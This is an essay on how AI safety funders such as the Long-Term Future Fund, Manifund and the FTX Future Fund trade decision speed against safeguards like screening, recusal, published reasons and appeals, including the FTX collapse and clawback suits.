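Funders of alignment research disagree about how much weight to give this risk. They debated it in the comments on *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), a post by Long-Term Future Fund manager Linch Zhang ("longtermist" donors give priority to the long-run future). Austin Chen of Manifund compared grants to early investments in start-ups, where one enormous success makes up for 99 failures and the worst mistake is to miss it. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a grant could pay for combative and unconvincing outreach, or for somebody who handles dangerous information carelessly. In alignment research, a project might also make AI systems more capable without making them safer.

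Chen agreed that the risk was real and thought the value of screening depended on the numbers. In one of his examples, one project out of 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing. Funding them all yields +600. Screening out the four harmful projects would add 400, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of also rejecting the best project is below 40%. In his other example, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding them all yields −1,000. Screening out the harmful ones is then worthwhile even if it also rejects both good projects. Chen's intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that they often look unimpressive at the start. He said his own company, Manifold, had looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for a grant.

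Having many independent funders makes it more likely that good projects get funded, but also that harmful ones do. If five funders each have a 50% chance of missing a good project, there is a 3% chance that all five miss it. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful one, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. Philosophers call this second effect, in which the most optimistic decision-maker determines what happens, the unilateralist's curse.

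A funder can check an applicant's character quickly if they already know the person. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* describes how an individual grantmaker filters out people who seem to lack integrity, because they are more likely to do damage. The grantmaker often observes potential grantees over a long time as friends and collaborators, which makes the check quick when a request comes in. This favours people in the grantmaker's circle, because strangers need references, which take time.

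### Projects that other funders have refused

Adverse selection is a particular danger for a donor entering a field where others have been choosing projects for years, because those funders have already rejected a disproportionate number of the projects still looking for money. Suppose 30% of all projects are good, and an established funder approves 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Only 14% of the projects it rejects are good. A newcomer who sees only the rejected projects but assumes 30% are good will be far too generous.

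Zhang gave anonymised examples from the Long-Term Future Fund. One academic proposed what looked like a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was already common there. Other applicants had produced mediocre results, or none, with earlier grants. In some cases Zhang looked into rumours and found credible evidence of problems such as plagiarism or faked data. Other funders or private donors later supported many of the projects he listed. Several donors had told another manager that they were funding a project because they were sure the Long-Term Future Fund would support it and they could do so faster. In several of those cases the fund had already rejected the project.

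But Zhang also described a case in which caution was a mistake. He was investigating some minor worries about an applicant when he learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. When he followed up later, he was fairly sure that none of his worries had come true.

A refusal is also weaker evidence when reviewers are inconsistent. If the established funder had approved 50% of the good projects and 30% of the bad ones, 23% of the projects it refused would be good, not far below the original 30%. Some applicants have never been refused by anyone. In the discussion that Zhang hosted in September 2023, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated that only about 10% of the Long-Term Future Fund's better-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. The grantmaker warned against concluding that a project was poor value just because Open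 Philanthropy had not funded it, since its staff were short of time.

Funders could address this by consulting each other, but that takes time too. Chen said that Manifund had checked with other funders on two of about 20 grants. He thought checks were worthwhile only for grants above roughly $50,000. A fund that works in rounds can send a colleague 40 names at once, while a rolling fund has to ask about each application separately and wait for the slowest reply. A funder can limit the delay by announcing that a grant will go ahead in 48 hours unless somebody objects.

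Sharing opinions can also lead funders to make the same mistakes. One commenter objected that if an acquaintance's doubts about an applicant spread privately among grantmakers, one person's judgement may cost the applicant every chance of funding. Zhang agreed that funders should not tell each other merely that a proposal fell below their bar, or share opinions of work that others could read for themselves. But he wanted them to share what they had learned about misconduct, and expert advice that another funder would struggle to obtain. This seems sensible, because it saves other funders an investigation while leaving them to judge the project themselves.

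### The dispute over written criteria

In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group accused the main AI safety funders of choosing grants by intuition. Several of them had refused to support his group, so he had an interest in the matter, but he had also spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges awarded a set number of points for each criterion and published the totals. He wanted AI safety funders to write similar scoring guides and let staff overrule the points if they explained why. He argued that a written guide makes evaluators less likely to favour projects that merely appeal to them, and estimated that it would cost about half a percent of the money granted.

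One grantmaker told him they worried that applicants would chase points, for example by holding more meetings with less important congressional staff. A Long-Term Future Fund manager doubted that any well-run fund had formal criteria, and said the fund deliberately included people with different principles. Another had once hoped to estimate how much each project would reduce the chance of catastrophe, but now thought such estimates were too difficult and that everyone had to rely on best guesses.

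The funders did have some structure for making decisions. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved it if the average passed a threshold, which rose to 2.9 when money was short. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations for its AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, and weighed them as a whole. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, in *Our grantmaking process*, also looks for a track record and a clear account of how the work would reduce the risk, though it will support a project with a vaguer case. None of these lists includes point values for individual criteria.

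The peer-review studies suggest that scoring guides would help less than the critic hoped. NIH reviewers share written criteria and a common scale, but those Pier and colleagues studied still did not agree. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and more structured reviews are among the changes most likely to improve agreement, but they expect only small gains. The homelessness guides also gave points for things a judge could count, such as the number of apartments a programme provided, and alignment proposals contain few such things.

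Written criteria would not slow a funder down, because staff write them once and applicants who can see they have no chance may not apply. The criteria might even speed up decisions at a fund like the Long-Term Future Fund, whose chair had to check some evaluators' work by reading the full applications. If every evaluator had answered the same few questions, she could have compared their answers and reread only the doubtful cases.

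## What speed costs in accountability and open access

Written criteria help outsiders see whether a funder favours people it already knows. Public agencies accept some delay to guard against favouritism. Their procedures are meant to give unfamiliar applicants equal access, keep conflicts of interest out of decisions, put reasons on record and give rejected applicants recourse. Private AI safety funders do less on most of these counts, but speed is only part of the reason. They have fewer legal duties, and overworked staff cut corners at slow funders too.

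### Access for strangers

Any eligible applicant who reads the call for proposals can enter a federal competition. A professor with no contacts at NSF could enter its 2023 AI safety competition, but an independent researcher could not.

Private funders often have more open formal application rules than government agencies. Lightcone Commons accepts applications from any nonprofit, company or individual, according to Zvi. The Long-Term Future Fund took applications from anyone at any time. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh writes that he hopes the fund's successor will still let people apply without an introduction.

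Even when anyone can apply for a grant, applicants can be treated unequally. In the comments on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a former manager wrote that managers had considerable power but very little time. They relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they knew of were much more likely to get money. The fund easily found good candidates within effective altruism but tended to miss promising people outside it. It also made fewer ambitious grants, because new organisations and unfamiliar ideas took the longest to assess. The manager had left for other reasons but did not return, partly because they were uncomfortable moving money within existing social circles under little supervision. This is one person's recollection and doesn't include a count of the strangers the fund turned away, but it is more believable because the manager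 was criticising their own work.

The managers lacked working hours, and a longer process would not have given them more. SFF takes months to complete a round, yet Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that "substantial reliance on heuristics" was inevitable. Applicants the evaluator doesn't know gain nothing from a five-month wait if the evaluator spends a few minutes on their application.

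The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried to be both fast and open. Its update on its first months (FTX Future Fund, 2022) reports that it gave people three weeks to answer an open call, received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69. Although it had hoped to attract technology founders it didn't know, most of the applications that interested it came from people already working in its areas or from the effective altruism community. Three weeks may have been too short for news of the call to spread, but the result also suggests that an open call alone brings in few outsiders.

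The fund had more success with regranting. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to support him in biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm. The regrantor's search reached someone an open call might have missed, but a student whose paper the regrantor had not read would not have received an offer.

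Slow federal review can produce unequal results too. Donna Ginther and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2011 that Black applicants to NIH were ten percentage points less likely than white applicants to win funding, after controlling for training, earlier awards, publications and employer. The gap doesn't prove that reviewers discriminated, because the data can't capture everything about an application, but it persisted despite months of review. AI safety funders do not seem to publish comparable figures, so we can't tell whether their faster decisions are more or less fair.

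### Conflicts of interest

NSF bars reviewers with disqualifying conflicts of interest, which slows the search for reviewers in a small field. These rules do not keep out every outside interest, because political appointees now evaluate awards too.

AI safety funders tend to choose evaluators who know the field, which is small enough that its members know each other. This raised concerns about conflicts of interest when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. Its managers planned to spend most of their remaining $2.8 million through Lightcone Commons, which one of them, Oliver Habryka, had founded. To avoid the appearance of a conflict, Lightcone waived its 3% platform fee and the 2% fee that evaluators earn on money allocated through them, together worth at most about $140,000. Under *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a commenter welcomed the waiver but thought it missed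 the larger problem of bias in who receives the money, since many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

Recusal easily deals with some of this if the fund has enough evaluators. Suppose each evaluator has a close tie to 30% of applicants, and the fund wants two readers without ties for every application. If the ties are independent, a panel of three will have too few such readers for 22% of applications, and a panel of five for 3%. Real ties overlap, because a well-known applicant may know the whole panel, so a fund would sometimes need an outside reader. Finding one takes days if the fund keeps a list.

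The Future Fund screened regrants for conflicts of interest and still usually approved them within 72 hours. But it did not publish regrantors' names, so outsiders could not check for conflicts themselves. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, Nathan Young passed on reports that groups of friends had performed for regrantors, and at least one story of a regrantor funding people they found attractive. These are second-hand accounts without names, and weak evidence of how common such behaviour was. Austin Chen of Manifund respected the reason for the secrecy, to avoid distorting relationships in the community, but suspected that the secrecy had not really worked. Manifund names its regrantors, which adds no delay.

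### Reasons on the record

NSF and NIH publish a searchable record of their awards, which gives the recipient, the amount and a summary of the project for each one. They do not publish the reviews, so the public can see what the agencies funded but not why they chose it over the proposals they rejected.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to publish payout reports that explained individual grants. Asya Bergal stopped requiring them because the managers were overwhelmed with applications, and the fund switched to a database. She had hoped that managers would write reports voluntarily, but in hindsight thought it was obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement. The fund had published a new payout report by the time she stepped down.

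Bergal also let some grantees opt out of public reporting. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, 11% of the money the fund recommended from January 2022 to April 2023 went to grants that it did not report publicly. At the fund's 2022–23 rate of giving, that would be about $1.3 million. She argued that both changes gave up public knowledge in return for more good grants, and she thought optional reporting had brought in better opportunities. Donors cannot check this because they cannot examine the unreported grants.

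The reports suffered because of the workload, but the unreported grants were possible because a private funder is free to allow them. A slower fund could have allowed unreported grants too.

Writing reasons after payment does not delay that grant, but it can delay the applications behind it, especially when a fund has little spare capacity. If each of the fund's 263 grants in 2022–23 had needed half an hour of writing, the work would have taken about 130 hours, or 5% of its staff time. A manager who can judge ten applications a month would then judge 9.5. If eight arrive a month, the average wait in the queueing model rises from 15 days to 20. If nine arrive, it doubles from 30 days to 60.

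Private funders' grant records may also not last. The Future Fund listed its public grants on a website that later disappeared. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* relays figures that Reuters had to take from archived copies.

### Recourse after a refusal

NSF sends rejected applicants their reviews, without the reviewers' names, and lets them ask the agency to reconsider. NIH accepts appeals over flaws in the review, such as bias or missing expertise, but not over differences of scientific opinion. A successful NIH appeal normally leads to another review, which may add months. Federal grantees can also go to court, and some recovered grants terminated in 2025 that way.

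The head of the Washington advocacy group who argued for scoring guides published the rejections he received from AI safety funders. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter and cited the volume of applications as its reason for giving no feedback. Open Philanthropy gave no scores and wrote that the group's strengths were an imperfect match for its activities. SFF forwarded anonymous comments and allowed one round of follow-up questions. One Recommender admitted relying mostly on what people in Washington had told them, which gave the applicant something to dispute.

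Speed explains more of the gap in feedback to applicants than it does of the other gaps. NSF's outside reviewers already write down their opinions for the programme officer, so sending copies to the applicant takes almost no extra work. A reviewer who reads a proposal for four minutes and enters only a score has no written comments to send. Speed explains less about appeals, because a private donor has no duty to hear one however long the decision took. Rejected applicants can try another funder, but that helps less when the second funder asks the first for its opinion.

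Chen has proposed an "AI safety court" that would hear disputes, publish its verdicts and reasons, and take the parties much less effort than a lawsuit. Young also wanted somewhere to report misconduct, but couldn't see how to avoid a chilling effect. Both ideas mainly address allegations about people's behaviour, so the court would be much less useful to someone who thinks a grantmaker misjudged their research.

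### What happened at the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund launched publicly in late February 2022. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI. Its staff found 25 of these, worth $73 million, and another 168, worth $31 million, came through regranting. According to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), the fund first invited 21 regrantors, typically with budgets from $250,000 to a few million dollars. It soon expanded the group to more than 100. Staff reviewed the regrantors' recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. The fund estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to projects it would probably have supported without deferring to the regrantor.

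FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to. The Deep Dive describes some beneficiaries who had no money and others who feared having to repay what they had or wondered whether they should keep it.

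The repayment demands lasted much longer than the fund had. FTX's lawyers gave the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post by Open Philanthropy's in-house legal team, quotes the examiner's finding that FTX had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. FTX's lawyers had concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they would return, but the post reports that many people with grants under $50,000 had received letters. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that the charity, which then housed the Long-Term Future Fund, had repaid $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. An independent investigation had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud.

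The FTX estate also sued two organisations behind today's quick grant programmes. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs Lightcone Commons, among the defendants in a case filed that May. OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Manifold Markets Inc* (2024) records a claim for $508,000 on 8 November. The estate has since added Manifund to that suit and raised the demand to at least $1,508,000, according to Protos' *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*. The extra million equals an investment in Manifold that the FTX Future Fund had reported in 2022. The case was still open in September 2026.

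For most other grantees, the threat ended when the estate's deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, two years after the collapse. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* notes an exception for anyone who had signed an agreement extending the deadline. In the comments, a grantee in New Zealand thought the limit there might be six years. Another had waited until the deadline and then donated all of a small grant to charity.

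One lawsuit shows why a careful grantee had little protection. Goodly Labs, a nonprofit, received $500,000 on 8 March 2022 and $185,000 that October. The first payment came within about two weeks of the fund's launch and appears to be a regrant that the fund listed for Goodly's Public Editor project, which labels misinformation. Goodly asked the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware to dismiss the estate's claims, and in February 2026 the judge dismissed one for unjust enrichment but allowed the fraudulent-transfer claims to continue (*Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*).

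Unjust enrichment usually requires some wrongdoing or mistake by the recipient, and the estate had alleged none. But a fraudulent-transfer claim can rest on the donor's conduct alone. The estate says money taken from customers passed through FTX's foundation to Goodly on the same day, and that donations helped hide the fraud by improving Bankman-Fried's image. The judge had to take these allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling doesn't decide whether Goodly must pay.

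Neither claim depends on how long the Future Fund spent reviewing the grant. If the fund had taken seven months from application to payment, roughly the time at NSF for a programme without deadlines, its first money would have gone out at the end of September, six weeks before the collapse. Fewer grantees would have faced demands for repayment, and more would have been promised money they never received. Speed did increase the sum at risk, because a slower fund could not have paid out so much in its first four months, but slower payment would not have made the money any less tainted.

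The useful check would have been on the donor. Effective Ventures made its donor checks more rigorous after FTX collapsed, and a funder needs to check each donor only once, so applicants wait no longer. It is doubtful that such a check would have exposed FTX, which had also fooled its investors. In the LessWrong discussion, Young argued that Open Philanthropy should have paid for investigations of Bankman-Fried and of its own main donors, however awkward, and he invited investigative journalists to apply to Lightcone Commons. Journalists with independent funding could more easily publish what they learned about the field's funders.

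### Safeguards that cost days and safeguards that cost months

The table gives rough delays for an applicant, using the waiting formula and NSF's average time to a decision.

| Safeguard | Added wait for the applicant | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Hours to a few days | Passing the file to a colleague |
| Published reasons | None before payment | Staff write them afterwards |
| Checks after payment | None before payment | Results affect later grants |
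| Check on the donor | None | Staff do it before opening the fund |
| Open call once a year | Six months on average | Waiting for the deadline |
| Outside panel | Much of NSF's six-month review | Finding reviewers and arranging a meeting |

A funder that accepts applications year-round can be as open to people it doesn't know as one that holds an annual call. It can also avoid part of the delay of a review panel. Two outside experts reading separately could reply within a week or two, and a rejected applicant could respond to their written comments. The applicant would lose little by missing the panel's discussion, since different panels still disagree about the same proposal after discussing it.

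Reviewing grants after payment, as SFF does when it scores Speculation Grants, works best for small grants, because a later review cannot recover money already spent or undo the harm from publishing dangerous information. A fund could therefore decide on most grants quickly and review the few that could cause serious harm more slowly. The Future Fund did some of this, warning applicants that large grants and those affecting whole communities would go through a separate process.

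### Applicants who cannot wait

Delay is also a barrier to access. A researcher with three months' savings can't wait a year for an answer, as a tenured professor or someone with rich parents could. In the queueing model, raising the average wait from 30 days to 60 raises the share of applicants still without an answer after 90 days from 5% to 22%. Any of these applicants living on three months' savings would have run out of money before hearing, and the successful ones would still have to wait for payment.

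Missed deadlines make this worse, because they favour people who know whom to chase. The Future Fund aimed to decide on most open-call proposals within 14 days and largely did so, according to its staff. One applicant, who had expected to hear by 20 April 2022, wrote to the fund, heard nothing for eight days and got an answer only after raising it in a public forum. Two friends of another commenter had heard back a few weeks after they asked. Newcomers may not know that chasing is acceptable, or may fear it will count against them.

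A quick refusal also has some value, because the person can still apply elsewhere. One applicant the Future Fund turned down still praised its light paperwork and fast decisions, and hoped other funders would copy them.

Federal agencies rarely have to confront the harm that slow decisions do to applicants, because the researchers least able to afford a long wait are usually ineligible. If NSF opened its AI safety competitions to independent researchers without changing the timetable, many of them still could not afford to wait for a decision.
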